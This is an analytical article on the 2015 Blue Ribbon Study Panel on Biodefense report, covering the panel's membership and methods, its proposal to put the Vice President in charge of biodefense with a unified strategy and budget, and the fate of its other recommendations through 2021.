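# A National Blueprint for Biodefense: the 2015 report of the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense

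## Who wrote the report and what it found wrong

*A National Blueprint for Biodefense* assesses how ready the United States was for biological attacks, laboratory accidents and epidemics. The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, made up of six former senior officials and legislators from both parties, published it on 28 October 2015 and presented it to a Senate committee that afternoon. The panel concluded that the country was badly prepared, chiefly because many agencies shared the work and nobody was in charge of all of it. Its first recommendation was to put the Vice President in charge.

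The panel used "biodefense" to mean preventing, detecting, responding to and recovering from biological harm, whether deliberate, accidental or natural. This definition covers the work of farm inspectors, hospital administrators and intelligence analysts as well as soldiers, and many of the problems the panel found were gaps in coordination between them.

### The panel and its task

Joseph Lieberman and Tom Ridge chaired the panel. Lieberman had represented Connecticut in the Senate for 24 years and led its homeland security committee for six, according to CIDRAP's *Panel report recommends blueprint for fixing biodefense gaps* (2015), a news summary from a university research center on infectious disease. Ridge, a former governor of Pennsylvania, was the first Secretary of Homeland Security. The other members were Donna Shalala, a former Secretary of Health and Human Services; Tom Daschle,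 a former Senate majority leader and a target of the 2001 anthrax letters; James Greenwood, a former congressman; and Kenneth Wainstein, a homeland security adviser to President George W. Bush.

Several panel members had helped build the system they were judging. In 1998 Shalala lent the White House its first official to work formally on biodefense policy, and in 2002 Ridge set up a biodefense office in the Homeland Security Council, a White House body that President Obama later merged into the National Security Council staff. The members acknowledged this history in their preface and accepted a share of the blame.

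Accounts of where the idea came from differ. The panel credited Robert Kadlec, its founding staff director, a physician and retired Air Force colonel who had run biodefense policy in the Bush White House. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, issued a press release about the report, *Groundbreaking study examines national biodefense vulnerabilities*. In it, the institute's president, Kenneth Weinstein (no relation to the panel member whose name differs by a letter), traced the idea to Hudson's belief that the government was neglecting the problem. Hudson hosted the panel together with the Inter-University Center for Terrorism Studies at the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies. Universities, foundations and companies paid for the work, and some of the companies made biodefense products.

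Neither Congress nor the President had asked for the study. The panel's members wrote that they "provided this charge to ourselves," which left them free to set its scope. They had planned to cover chemical threats too, but dropped them because they judged the biological danger more pressing. Hudson Institute (2014) had announced the study for spring 2015, but it came out that autumn. Because the panel was independent, no agency had a duty to open its files to the panel or to answer its recommendations.

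The group stayed together after publication and later renamed itself the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, now hosts it. Lieberman died in March 2024, and Shalala now chairs the commission with Ridge.

### How the panel worked

Five research questions guided the study. Were the government's priorities correct? Did its investments match the challenge? Would moving existing money around be enough, or did the country need new funding? Which past efforts had brought a significant return? What else should the country do?

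The panel and its staff first read the earlier commissions' reports, presidential directives, laws, agency plans and budgets, and audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress. They then held four day-long meetings at Hudson, covering threat awareness (4 December 2014), prevention and protection (14 January 2015), surveillance and detection (12 March 2015), and response and recovery (1 April 2015). Speakers included current and former members of Congress, local health officials, a fire chief, company executives and the director of the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA). BARDA is the federal office that funds late-stage development of medical countermeasures, the vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests used against a biological threat.

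Four outside groups also ran workshops and reported on them at the third meeting. A hospital coalition in Indianapolis covered hospital preparedness, New York City's health department covered the problems of large cities, and Texas A&M's health sciences center covered diseases that pass between animals and people. The Alliance for Biosecurity, in Washington, covered the development and purchase of medical countermeasures.

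The panel took the subjects of its four meetings from a 2004 presidential directive, *Biodefense for the 21st Century*, which divides biodefense into the same four areas. Staff built a table that matched each speaker's findings and recommendations to the capabilities the directive requires. They then checked each entry through further policy research, interviews and the panel members' experience. The panel therefore judged the government largely by the government's own standard, though it went beyond the directive in pressing for more attention to animal health and to work abroad.

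This procedure is good at finding duties that overlap or that nobody holds, but much weaker at assessing spending. The panel conceded that it could hardly judge whether spending was adequate while the government had neither a strategy nor a budget to judge it by, so its second and third questions went mostly unanswered. The fourth also got less attention than it deserved, because the panel chose to describe the problems that speakers had called the worst "rather than catalog success."

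The panel devoted a session on the last afternoon to leadership, the subject of the report's central finding. Two of the three speakers, including Kadlec, had held the top biodefense post on the White House staff. They had firsthand knowledge of the problem, but they did not represent the full range of opinion on whether the White House should run biodefense.

The panel admitted to other limits. It lacked the money and other resources for site visits, and it used no statistical or other quantitative methods. It also described the study as wholly unclassified, so it could not examine some programs, budget papers and raw intelligence. But in endnote 6 the panel wrote that both classified and unclassified intelligence had informed its discussion of the threat, although it disclosed none. It did not explain this; perhaps members or speakers were drawing on what they had learned in office. Outside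 readers cannot check the discussion of the threat, which the panel itself called "necessarily high level and not highly specific."

### The case that the threat was growing

The panel began its argument about the threat with governments. It cited a State Department assessment that China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria were engaged in activities that served or could serve weapons programs, and were failing to comply with the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such arms. There were historical grounds for suspicion, since the Soviet Union had joined the treaty but, according to defectors and other sources, continued a large weapons program into the 1990s.

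As evidence of a terrorist threat, the panel cited the Islamic State's stated interest in biological weapons, as well as militias and lone individuals who had expressed an intent to use them and shown some capacity to develop them. It added that advances in biology had made the necessary resources easier to get. This evidence mostly concerns intent and access. The panel acknowledged in an endnote that resources and intent do not immediately produce a capability, but it should have included that caution in the main text.

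Recent outbreaks had already shown the natural threat. At a Senate hearing on the day the report was published, Senator Thomas Carper noted that Ebola had killed more than 11,000 people (transcript in Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Assessing the State of Our Nation's Biodefense*, 2016). Lieberman told the senators that the Department of Homeland Security had listed Ebola as a material threat for nearly a decade before the outbreak, yet no rapid test, vaccine or treatment was available when it came. He added that American hospitals lacked basic federal guidance on handling a case even after ten months of warning. Ridge remembered seeing Ebola on a list of worrying pathogens in his first weeks at the White House, in 2001. Lieberman also cited the 2015 avian influenza outbreak, which had led to the culling of almost 50 million birds.

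The last set of problems was in laboratories that the government runs or regulates. In 2014 staff found decades-old vials of smallpox virus in a freezer on the campus of the National Institutes of Health that earlier searches should have found. The same year, mishaps at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main federal public health agency, led to investigations and the closure of some of its laboratories, and a dangerous bacterium escaped from a Tulane University research center. In 2015 an Army site in Utah turned out to have shipped live anthrax by mistake. Some of these were failures of biosafety, which guards against accidental exposure and release, and others were failures of biosecurity, which keeps dangerous agents away from people who might misuse them. The panel observed that the closures also did harm, because they shut laboratories that the country relied on to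 test for biological threats.

Ebola and the laboratory lapses are the best-documented part of the panel's case, and they show that preparation was poor regardless of the terrorist threat. The prediction of an attack is weaker, because the panel wrote only that the United States would "likely" suffer one "at some point" and gave no date or odds.

### An imagined attack

The panel opened the report with a fictional scenario to make the danger concrete. In it, the chairman of a joint congressional inquiry speaks nine weeks after terrorists released an engineered virus in Washington during the 2016 Independence Day celebrations. The attack killed 6,053 Americans, including members of Congress and their staff. Other attackers infected livestock in rural areas, and thousands more people died in allied countries.

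Most of the speech lists failures. Intelligence agencies gave no warning, and three departments missed the release. Doctors and veterinarians had never seen the disease, so more than a week passed before anyone understood what was happening. There is still no treatment, and essential workers are staying home because they have no protection. The chairman then calls governors and seven senior federal officials to account for what happened, and the length of the witness list is part of the argument.

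The panel said the scenario was meant to show a catastrophic attack, the capabilities that several agencies would need at once, and the consequences of lacking them. The report later makes recommendations about many of the failures it depicts. The scenario is an illustration and has no value as a forecast. Its death toll is small compared with the "millions of fatalities" that the panel thought possible. The report's endnotes put annual American deaths from seasonal influenza at between 3,000 and 49,000. The imagined attack differs from seasonal influenza in that it is deliberate and sudden, and the government cannot cope with it.

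### What four earlier commissions had warned

Official bodies had said much of this before. The panel named four:

- The Hart-Rudman commission on national security, which reported between 1999 and 2001, recognized that epidemics could grow into pandemics and that scientific discoveries could serve harmful as well as peaceful ends.
- The 9/11 Commission warned in 2004 of terrorists' interest in weapons of mass destruction.
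- The Robb-Silberman commission on weapons intelligence, in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), made 74 recommendations for the intelligence agencies, whose weaknesses on biological threats it had described at length.
- The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, in *World at Risk* (2008), judged that terrorists were likelier to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one.

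The panel overstated its evidence when it credited the 9/11 Commission with the view that more than two dozen terrorist groups were pursuing biological materials. The Commission was quoting George Tenet, then the director of central intelligence, whose figure covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials together.

The 2008 commission also warned that unless the world acted decisively, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The panel left this forecast out of its summary. The director of national intelligence had endorsed it within a month, according to a follow-up by the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010). Terrorists did not carry out a mass-casualty biological attack by that date. This does not strictly refute the forecast, which was conditional, but it is a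 reason to treat confident statements about the likelihood of an attack with care.

The 2008 report was more accurate about organization, and it anticipated the panel. It found that no single senior person or office was directing policy against the spread and terrorist use of such weapons, and it recommended that the President appoint a principal adviser in the White House.

### The diagnosis

The panel reduced the government's failure to three absences. Biodefense had "no centralized leader," "no comprehensive national strategic plan" and "no all-inclusive dedicated budget."

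More than fifty political appointees in as many as a dozen departments and agencies were each responsible for some part of biodefense, and they mostly acted on their own. "Nobody is driving this bus," Lieberman told the Senate committee. The panel wanted the Vice President to lead biodefense because it thought no other official could speak for the President to every department.

Many biodefense plans already existed. The 2004 directive was the broadest, but it was more than ten years old, and a separate directive covered agriculture and food. A 2009 strategy dealt mainly with work abroad. The panel wanted a single national biodefense strategy that would cover every federal biodefense duty and make an agency responsible for each.

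Congressional committees, private researchers and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the President's budget request, arrived at different totals for biodefense spending because they had no common definition of it. The panel had to take its estimate, about $6 billion a year, from researchers at the University of Pittsburgh. It proposed a unified budget that would show all federal biodefense spending and match it to the strategy, while leaving the money in the agencies.

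The evidence for the three absences is strong, and much of it comes from public documents. The report is less clear about causes. Its preface calls weak central leadership the "root cause" of the country's vulnerability, but its introduction says the response to a biological event would probably fall short because too few people appreciated the threat and political will was lacking. If missing leadership is the cause, appointing a leader should help with the other problems. But a new appointee could meet the same indifference if leaders have been missing because presidents and legislators did not care enough.

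### How the report is organized

Ridge told the senators that the members had not wanted to write "one more report," since four studies had changed little. The Blueprint therefore divides its 33 recommendations into 87 action items, most of which name the official or body that should act. Lieberman spoke of about 100 action items, and CIDRAP printed that number, but the report's table lists 87. The first recommendation is in the introduction, and the others are in three chapters.

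| Part of the report | Recommendations | Action items | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1 | 2 | The Vice President's role |
| Coordination | 2–10 | 29 | Strategy, budget, congressional oversight, intelligence, animal health |
| Collaboration | 11–26 | 38 | Biosurveillance, emergency workers, hospitals, stockpiles, arms control |
| Innovation | 27–33 | 18 | Medical countermeasures, detectors, laboratory rules, global response |

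Coordination here means getting federal agencies to follow one plan, mainly through a Biodefense Coordination Council, a White House body chaired by the Vice President. Collaboration concerns the federal government's dealings with states, cities, tribes, hospitals and companies. It includes biosurveillance, which means collecting and combining data on people, animals and the environment to spot outbreaks early. Innovation covers areas where the panel thought existing tools or rules were inadequate.

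The report also gives every action item a deadline of one year, one to three years, or three to five years. On that schedule, the government would have finished the whole program by October 2020.

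## How the Vice President, a national strategy and a unified budget were meant to work

The panel's first five recommendations, on the Vice President, the Council, the strategy, the budget and congressional oversight, depend on one another. *Biodefense Indicators* (2016), the panel's progress report a year after the Blueprint, called the Vice President's appointment the "single best action" an administration could take. The panel expected that carrying out the other recommendations without it would only prolong the lack of coordination.

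### Four ways to put someone in charge

The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense compared four ways presidents had centralized leadership on a national problem: putting a department in charge, assigning the job to White House staff, naming a "czar", or turning to an elected official. The panel thought the last three administrations had tried one or more of these on biodefense, but that none had put anyone in charge of the whole field.

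The Department of Defense led on biological threats until 1969, when the United States gave up its offensive weapons program, and no civilian department successfully took its place. In 1977 President Carter asked the health department to produce a national strategy for pandemic influenza, but it could not get the rest of the government to follow its lead and never finished. President George W. Bush eventually took the task away from the department, and the White House published a strategy in 2005 and an implementation plan in 2006. That same year Congress made an assistant secretary of health responsible for coordinating preparedness and response across agencies, but the law did not cover the rest of biodefense. When Ebola reached the United States in 2014, President Obama chose a coordinator from outside the departments instead of the assistant secretary.

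When the H1N1 influenza pandemic arrived in 2009, the new health secretary had not yet taken office, so Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security, took charge. Her department followed some of its plans, set others aside, and made last-minute changes to rehearsed arrangements. The panel judged that it had limited success, and the White House took over. The influenza strategy is good evidence that one department struggles to lead its equals, but the H1N1 response is weaker evidence, because a leader in the White House would not necessarily stop a department from abandoning its own plans.

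White House staff have more access to the President, but their posts are not permanent. The post that Shalala helped fill in 1998 disappeared after the 2000 election. The Obama administration later spread the work of Bush's biodefense office among several parts of the National Security Council staff, and the panel found that people disagreed about whether this worked.

Congress had tried to make one such post permanent with a 2007 law that created a White House coordinator for preventing the spread and terrorist use of weapons of mass destruction. The coordinator was to write a comprehensive strategy with measurable targets and look for gaps and duplication in existing programs, much as the panel later wanted the Vice President to do for biodefense. Bush did not fill the post. Obama named Gary Samore in 2009 without seeking the Senate confirmation the law required, and Samore concentrated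 on nuclear weapons. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall took over the duties in 2013, also without confirmation, and left a year later. The post was vacant when the panel published its report. The panel concluded that presidents, not Congress, decide how to manage White House staff.

"Czar" is an informal name for someone a President appoints to handle one urgent problem. The panel's examples were Stewart Simonson for avian influenza, Ron Klain for Ebola and Richard Clarke for terrorism. Czars attract attention, but they often lack power because they oversee only one part of policy and their posts have no permanent standing. The category overlaps with that of White House staff, and the panel discussed the Ebola coordinator under both.

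### The Vice President's powers and the Council

That left an elected official, so Recommendation 1 would give the Vice President authority to coordinate the White House councils that deal with biodefense. The Vice President could review and advise on any agency's biodefense budget at any point in its preparation. The Vice President and OMB's director could together direct what agencies submitted.

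The history of the intelligence agencies suggests that the power to direct budget submissions matters more than the power to comment on them. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018), which developed the panel's budget proposals, cites that history as a precedent. Before the reforms that followed the attacks of September 2001, the director of central intelligence gathered all the intelligence budgets and could warn of gaps, but could not influence what the agencies asked for. Those reforms created the post of director of national intelligence, who is in charge of the main intelligence budget. The panel wanted the Vice President to have powers closer to those of the director of national intelligence. Congress would still decide how much each agency received.

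Recommendation 2 would create the Biodefense Coordination Council. An official at the level of deputy secretary would represent each department and agency with biodefense duties. The Vice President would add a state governor, a mayor, a territorial leader, a tribal leader and executives from critical industries. The panel cited the War Production Board of the Second World War as an example of such a body. The Council could have become very large. The Blueprint counted up to a dozen departments and agencies involved in biodefense, but by 2018 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense had identified 15 departments, eight independent agencies and the Smithsonian Institution.

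The Council would set priorities, give each agency specific deliverables and check on them periodically. The panel wanted it to work by consensus, even though it had just complained that White House groups seeking consensus sometimes produced diluted plans that everyone could accept but that changed little. Its example was the 2012 biosurveillance strategy. The Vice President's power to direct budget requests could help break a deadlock, and the panel may have been relying on that. But it did not explain how the Vice President would settle a dispute, and it let the agencies help write and evaluate their own deliverables.

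### The strategy and budget cycle

Recommendations 3 and 4 describe how the government would decide what to do and what to pay for. The deadlines below run from the Blueprint's publication in October 2015.

1. National Security Council staff collect every policy, law and treaty that creates a duty to defend against biological threats (within one year).
2. They and other White House offices list each requirement in those documents (within one year).
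3. OMB works out how much money has gone to each requirement, audits performance, and offers options for changing, moving or dropping requirements that no longer make sense (one to three years).
4. The Vice President uses this information to write the national biodefense strategy and a plan for carrying it out. Agencies answer for their parts of the plan, and Congress receives a progress report every year (one to three years).
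5. In an annual data call, OMB asks every agency to list its biodefense programs, with past spending and expected needs. The agency states which programs support a requirement in the strategy and which do not (first call within one year).
6. The Vice President and OMB's director look for gaps and overlaps. OMB uses the results in the guidance that it sends to agencies for the next year's budget (first analysis within one year), and later requires their requests to match the strategy (one to three years).
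7. The Council assigns deliverables under the strategy and evaluates progress (the Council itself starts within one year).
8. At the direction of Congress, GAO compares the available resources with the strategy's requirements. It also estimates what small, medium and large biological events would demand (one to three years).
9. Every four years the National Security Council staff review all the agencies involved, under the Vice President's management, and the Vice President sends Congress an updated strategy (first review in three to five years).

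The opening steps would have been a large job, since the panel's list of examples alone contained ten presidential directives, nine named laws and five international agreements or partnerships. The work might also have exposed outdated assumptions. Many plans relied on models of natural disease, although a weaponized pathogen can differ in how quickly and how severely it makes people ill. After the government declassified information from the old American weapons program, four departments had not revisited their estimates of the time and resources needed to treat victims.

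Under the panel's deadlines, agencies would answer the first data call within a year, but the strategy they were supposed to match their programs to might not appear for three. They could have used the list of existing requirements for the first round, although the panel did not suggest this. Their answers would then have shown how spending matched old policies, which might not have been the right ones.

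Under the existing system, each agency negotiates its request with OMB separately, and the President sends the results to Congress department by department. Under Recommendation 4, OMB would send Congress one analysis of biodefense spending across the government, with evidence of what the programs had achieved, an account of how they served the strategy, and a five-year plan. The agencies would keep their own money, so "integrated" describes the idea better than "unified". The commission made that change when it reprinted the recommendation in 2018. A 1984 law set a small precedent by directing OMB to consider all federal requests for Arctic research as one. The commission expected the process to take about three years to mature.

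The panel also wanted longer funding commitments for programs that would benefit from them. Congress had done this in 2004 with Project BioShield, committing $5.6 billion over ten years to buy medical countermeasures. Companies had little reason to develop products for which the government might be the only customer, and the advance commitment gave them a market.

### What Congress would have to do

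Congress's organization was part of the problem. The panel counted about two dozen committees with authority to oversee biodefense, most with one or two relevant subcommittees. It found only a handful active, and these tended to hold hearings after an outbreak or a federal blunder. Subjects such as animal disease surveillance and cooperation between military and civilian researchers received too little attention.

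Earlier commissions had urged Congress to reform its oversight of homeland security, which is spread across at least 108 committees and subcommittees. The panel asked for less because it thought the number of committees mattered less than how seldom they used their authority. Under Recommendation 5, House and Senate leaders would send each relevant committee to a classified briefing on the threat at the start of every session, then make sure the committees put biodefense on their agendas, including joint hearings. An appendix suggests 15 subjects for hearings. For the national strategy alone, it names six House and five Senate committees, so even this modest proposal would need a lot of cooperation.

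The Blueprint calls for Congress to mandate the unified budget, but Congress could later have dropped that mandate. By 2018 it had dropped a long-standing requirement for OMB to publish an annual analysis of homeland security spending across agencies, and the commission was asking Congress to restore that requirement.

### How much the government was spending

According to the Blueprint, the government spent nearly $80 billion on biodefense from fiscal 2001 to fiscal 2014, about 10 percent of it on programs solely for biodefense. The panel took the total from *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) and simplified its findings. The paper's total of $78.83 billion covers only civilian programs and includes $6.69 billion that the President had requested for 2014. The 10 percent share applies to recent years, while over the whole period programs solely for biodefense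 received $13.89 billion, or about 18 percent.

The total also fits the panel's definition of biodefense poorly. Sell and Watson left out money that was only for pandemic influenza, which makes the total too low for the panel's purposes because its definition includes natural outbreaks. But they also counted the full cost of many programs that serve other purposes too, such as grants that help hospitals prepare for any kind of disaster, which probably makes the total too high.

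Other researchers counted biodefense spending differently. For 2007, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, counted $1,447 million at the Department of Defense, while Sell and Watson counted $555 million, probably in part because they excluded programs that protect only troops. The Center counted $4 million at the Department of Commerce, while Sell and Watson counted $76 million. Both reported $186 million for the Department of Agriculture. Such large differences support the panel's case for an official definition and an annual data call. They also show that whoever writes the definition will strongly influence whether biodefense looks well funded.

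### An example: early research and advanced development

Medical countermeasures are one area where a unified budget could help. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for most of the early research, and BARDA pays for the costlier development of promising candidates. In fiscal 2014 NIH had $1.7 billion for its part, but only $257 million, about 15 percent, went to work on agents that the Department of Homeland Security had officially judged to be material threats to the country. BARDA received $415 million a year for advanced development.

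The panel could not see why advanced development, the more expensive stage, received about a quarter as much as the earlier stage. It noted figures from a 2010 presentation showing that drug companies put more than half of their budgets into advanced development, the Department of Defense about 30 percent and the health department 10 percent. By the panel's own figures, BARDA had nearly 20 percent of the combined NIH and BARDA money, still below the drug companies' share. BARDA's $415 million also excludes purchases of finished products, for which the President had requested another $250 million in 2014, according to Sell and Watson.

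A unified budget would put these sums side by side every year and connect each program to a requirement. Officials could see which threats had plenty of early research but no money to develop the results. They could also ask NIH to explain the 85 percent that went to other agents or to general research. Ellen Carlin, the panel's co-director, similarly expected a review of duties and spending to show where money was missing, redundant or misdirected (Myers, 2017, *Coordinating Government between Public Health Emergencies*).

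The figures alone could not show whether 15 percent was too little. Someone would still have to make scientific judgments and choices about risk. NIH's biodefense program pays for basic research on infection and immunity that can help against many diseases, including ones not on any official list. The panel warned that an inflexible list of priority diseases could leave the country exposed to new ones. The right balance between NIH and BARDA also depends on how many candidates are ready for advanced development and how often they fail. If few are ready, moving money to BARDA would achieve little.

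The agencies already had a joint budget for medical countermeasures. They prepare it through the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE), an interagency planning body, but the panel found that the 2014 edition gave little insight into NIH's priorities. A joint budget can estimate a funding gap, but Congress still has to decide whether to fill it. ASPR's *PHEMCE MYB*, which the health department's preparedness agency issued for fiscal 2023 to 2027, put the five-year need at $79.5 billion and projected a shortfall of $46.4 billion if funding stayed at the 2023 level. The estimated need was $15.5 billion higher than in the previous edition, partly because the agencies had begun to include the needs of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The series continues in ASPR's *PHEMCE Multiyear Budget* (2026), which covers work from basic research onward.

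### Testing the case for the Vice President

The panel's argument for the Vice President rests on four premises:

- Agencies will not work together on biodefense unless someone with authority over all of them makes them do so.
- Department heads, White House staff and czars lack that authority, or lose it when administrations change.
- The Vice President can act with the President's authority.
- Every administration has a Vice President, so the arrangement would outlast changes of party and personality.

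The failures that the panel described support the premise about agencies, but the history it recounted suggests that White House staff were more effective than it argued. While Bush's biodefense office was operating, the White House finished the influenza strategy that the health department could not and issued the 2004 biodefense directive. This suggests that staff can do the job when a President backs them, and that problems arise when the next President reorganizes.

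The Vice President's authority also comes from the President. The panel wrote that the Vice President can act for the President "when imbued with authority as the President's proxy", but a President could give the same authority to someone else. The panel came close to admitting this in its introduction, where it wrote that a number of White House offices could house the responsibility and that the President's backing helps whatever a person's title. Even so, it claimed that no other official could do the job.

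So the case for putting the Vice President in charge depends heavily on the office being permanent. A President can leave a coordinator's post empty, as Bush did, or break up a biodefense office, as Obama did, but cannot abolish the vice presidency. That is an advantage, but a later President could still take biodefense away from the Vice President. The panel had conceded that Congress cannot dictate how a President uses White House staff, and it wrote that presidents should keep their flexibility on biodefense too. It addressed Recommendation 1 to the White House alone and proposed no law that would bind a later President. Myers, a political scientist, asked whether future administrations would want to fix the Vice President's duties in this way. The panel's claim that its plan "will ensure" attention from every administration is therefore too strong.

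In 2018, the commission proposed adding a deputy assistant to the President on the National Security Council staff to support the Vice President and handle daily policy. A Vice President with many other duties would need such help, but posts of this kind had repeatedly disappeared.

Much of the cycle could run without the Vice President. OMB can collect spending data, GAO can look for gaps, and Congress can require both. A powerful leader matters most when an agency resists the result, such as by refusing to give up a duplicate program. The agency will then want to know whether the President supports the Vice President. The panel had blamed the country's weakness partly on a lack of political will, and a President without that will is unlikely to overrule a cabinet secretary on the Vice President's behalf.

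The panel's precedent was Al Gore's leadership of the National Performance Review, a task force on government performance that President Clinton set up in 1993. The panel said Gore was critical to producing a bill based on the review. In its account, Congress did not pass that bill but did pass the Government Performance and Results Act, which addressed many of the same recommendations, and Gore then held agencies to it. Part of this account is doubtful because the Act became law in August 1993, a month before the review published its recommendations. The example still shows that a Vice President can press agencies to change when the President has asked for it, though not that the next Vice President will inherit the task.

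In 2018, the commission cited a closer precedent, naming a Vice President's support as one reason BioShield's ten-year funding became law. That case involved biodefense money, though the Vice President was supporting a single program rather than running all of biodefense.

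## What the other 28 recommendations asked for

The other 28 recommendations describe the work the Vice President would oversee, from gathering intelligence to treating patients. The report spreads them over three chapters, but they are easier to follow when grouped by function.

| Function | No. | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and attribution | 6 | Appoint a national intelligence manager for biological threats; treat biological weapons as a separate intelligence topic; share assessments more widely |
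| | 9 | Set up a formal process for deciding who was behind an attack; put the FBI in charge of the National Bioforensics Analysis Center |
| Laboratories and data | 24 | Protect stored pathogen data from cyberattack |
| | 32 | Review and overhaul the Select Agent Program, which regulates work with dangerous pathogens and toxins |
| Work abroad | 25 | Develop three proposals for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention |
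| | 33 | Build an international system for responding quickly to human and animal outbreaks |
| Military support and cleanup | 26 | Make cooperation between military and civilian agencies permanent; clarify how the military would help after an attack |
| | 10 | Put the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in charge of decontamination; monitor the health of exposed people |
| Animal health and biosurveillance | 7 | Bring animal and environmental health into biodefense plans; create a national list of reportable animal diseases; rank emerging diseases by threat |
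| | 11 | Publish the plan for carrying out the 2012 biosurveillance strategy |
| | 12 | Create a planning committee that works with states, cities, tribes and private groups |
| | 13 | Decide whether the National Biosurveillance Integration System can work; reward organizations that share data |
| | 14 | Collect more data on animal disease; fund the national network of animal health laboratories; write guidance on infected pets and wildlife |
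| Air detection | 31 | Replace the BioWatch sensors within five years or switch them off |
| Responders and health departments | 15 | Offer emergency workers vaccines, medicine kits and standards for protective equipment |
| | 16 | Share more intelligence about biological threats with state and local responders |
| | 17 | Fund local preparedness grants at the authorized level or the President's request, whichever is higher |
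| Hospitals | 18 | Write infection-control guidance before an outbreak and train staff to use it |
| | 19 | Cap administrative costs at 3 percent of hospital preparedness money; evaluate the program |
| | 20 | Tie Medicare and Medicaid payments to preparedness |
| | 21 | Sort hospitals into tiers by their ability to treat dangerous infections |
| Medical countermeasures | 8 | Match NIH research to the government's countermeasure priorities |
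| | 22 | Write a framework for distributing countermeasures, with local and private partners |
| | 23 | Store part of the national stockpile in cities that can dispense it quickly |
| | 27 | Spend at least 10 percent of BARDA's budget on innovative technologies; create a bank of vaccine antigens |
| | 28 | Fund countermeasure programs at authorized levels; restore ten-year purchasing money |
| | 29 | Give BARDA control of its own contracts |
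| | 30 | Develop rapid tests for use at the patient's side |

Most of the outcomes below come from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021), in which the panel's members reviewed the status of their recommendations as of January 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The members were therefore judging the response to their own advice.

### Intelligence, laboratories and work abroad

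Several intelligence agencies tracked parts of the biological threat but coordinated little. The panel wanted one manager to coordinate their work (Recommendation 6). Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, declined to create the post because the manager for weapons of mass destruction already covered biological weapons. In January 2021 President Biden ordered a review of the subject and suggested creating the post.

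Attribution means working out who caused a biological event. The panel found that officials had no agreed standard of proof for it (9). The FBI took over daily operation of the forensics center in 2018, while the Department of Homeland Security kept the building. But the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense reported that officials still had no formal process for making decisions. If investigators had traced COVID-19 to an attack or a laboratory accident, the White House would have had no settled way to weigh the evidence before imposing sanctions or taking stronger action.

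On laboratory rules (32), the panel argued that locking up pathogens mattered less now that scientists could make some from scratch. But the laboratory lapses of 2014 and 2015 involved stocks that laboratories already held, so physical security still mattered a great deal. The panel also thought the rules discouraged useful research without always improving safety. It wanted a federal advisory board to review the Select Agent Program within six months, because the two departments that run the program had also led the previous review. It asked for the best possible safety and the smallest possible burden, but did not say which should take priority when they conflict.

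The proposal on pathogen data (24) involves a similar tension. Scientists share genetic sequences through cloud services and insecure networks, and the panel feared that an enemy could use the sequences to engineer a weapon. It wanted federal research funding to come with security conditions that would not obstruct legitimate sharing.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for checking that members comply. The United States rejected a draft of one in 2001 because it thought the draft would not let inspectors reach clear judgments. The panel wanted three new proposals before the treaty's review conference in December 2016 (25), but did not offer one itself. In an endnote it named perhaps the most important obstacle, the difficulty of judging what people who work with biological agents intend.

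The Ebola outbreak showed that the World Health Organization lacked the transport and supplies for a large, fast response. The panel proposed a partnership that would draw on delivery companies as well as governments (33). It hoped to build the partnership through the Global Health Security Agenda, an international program begun in 2014. By 2021 the American part of that program still had no basis in law, and the commission asked Congress to provide one, along with steadier funding.

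At home, the panel wanted clearer rules for military help (26) and a single agency responsible for cleanup (10). The EPA at first resisted cleaning the congressional offices contaminated in 2001, and estimates of the cost of cleaning one postal building ran as high as $130 million. A 2017 federal plan named the EPA as the lead agency for inland cleanup, but Congress had not written that duty into law by January 2021.

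### Spotting an outbreak early

About 60 percent of emerging infectious diseases reach people through animals, according to research the panel cited. Yet the United States had no national list of reportable animal diseases comparable to its list for people. In April 2020, the Department of Agriculture proposed a rule to create one, but it had not finished the rule by January 2021. The government had not ranked emerging diseases either (7).

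The network of animal health laboratories did better (14). Congress had authorized $15 million a year for it and provided the full amount in fiscal 2016, according to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense's list of early results (2016). A 2018 law doubled the authorized amount to $30 million, but the network received only about $16.8 million in fiscal 2019. The commission still marked the item complete, which is hard to reconcile with the panel's demand for funding at the authorized level, although the network could also draw on separate farm-security money.

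#### Combining the data

The National Biosurveillance Integration System had a larger problem. Congress had told the Department of Homeland Security to combine data on people, animals, plants, food and the environment, but had not required other agencies to share theirs. For example, the system had no real-time access to the Department of Agriculture's data on food animals or to records from veterans' hospitals.

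GAO had found much the same, according to ASIS International's *Urgent Calls for Bio Reform*, an article in a security trade magazine. The 14 departments and agencies that worked with the center running the system told GAO that the center's reports mostly repeated what they already knew. Some were reluctant to share data because they did not know how the center would use it. Legal limits and a fear that early news of an animal disease could damage trade also hindered sharing. GAO's options ranged from giving the center a stronger coordinating role to repealing the law behind it.

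The panel thought the White House could force agencies to cooperate. It also suggested offering data owners rewards, such as access to the combined analysis, and having an independent third party hold the data temporarily (13). If the system still could not work, the panel said the government should close it. The rewards may have been the better idea, because a presidential order can overcome an agency's reluctance but cannot remove a legal limit. By January 2021 neither the White House nor the department had done the assessment, and the government had no integrated federal data on COVID-19.

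#### BioWatch

BioWatch is a network of air samplers that the Department of Homeland Security began installing in 2003 and operates in a few dozen cities. Workers collect the filters by hand and take them to public health laboratories, which test them for the genetic material of a few pathogens. An alert can take up to 36 hours. Elsewhere in the Blueprint, the panel noted that for some diseases, people may need drugs within as little as 48 hours. If that period starts when the pathogen is released, a 36-hour wait for an alert could use up three-quarters of it.

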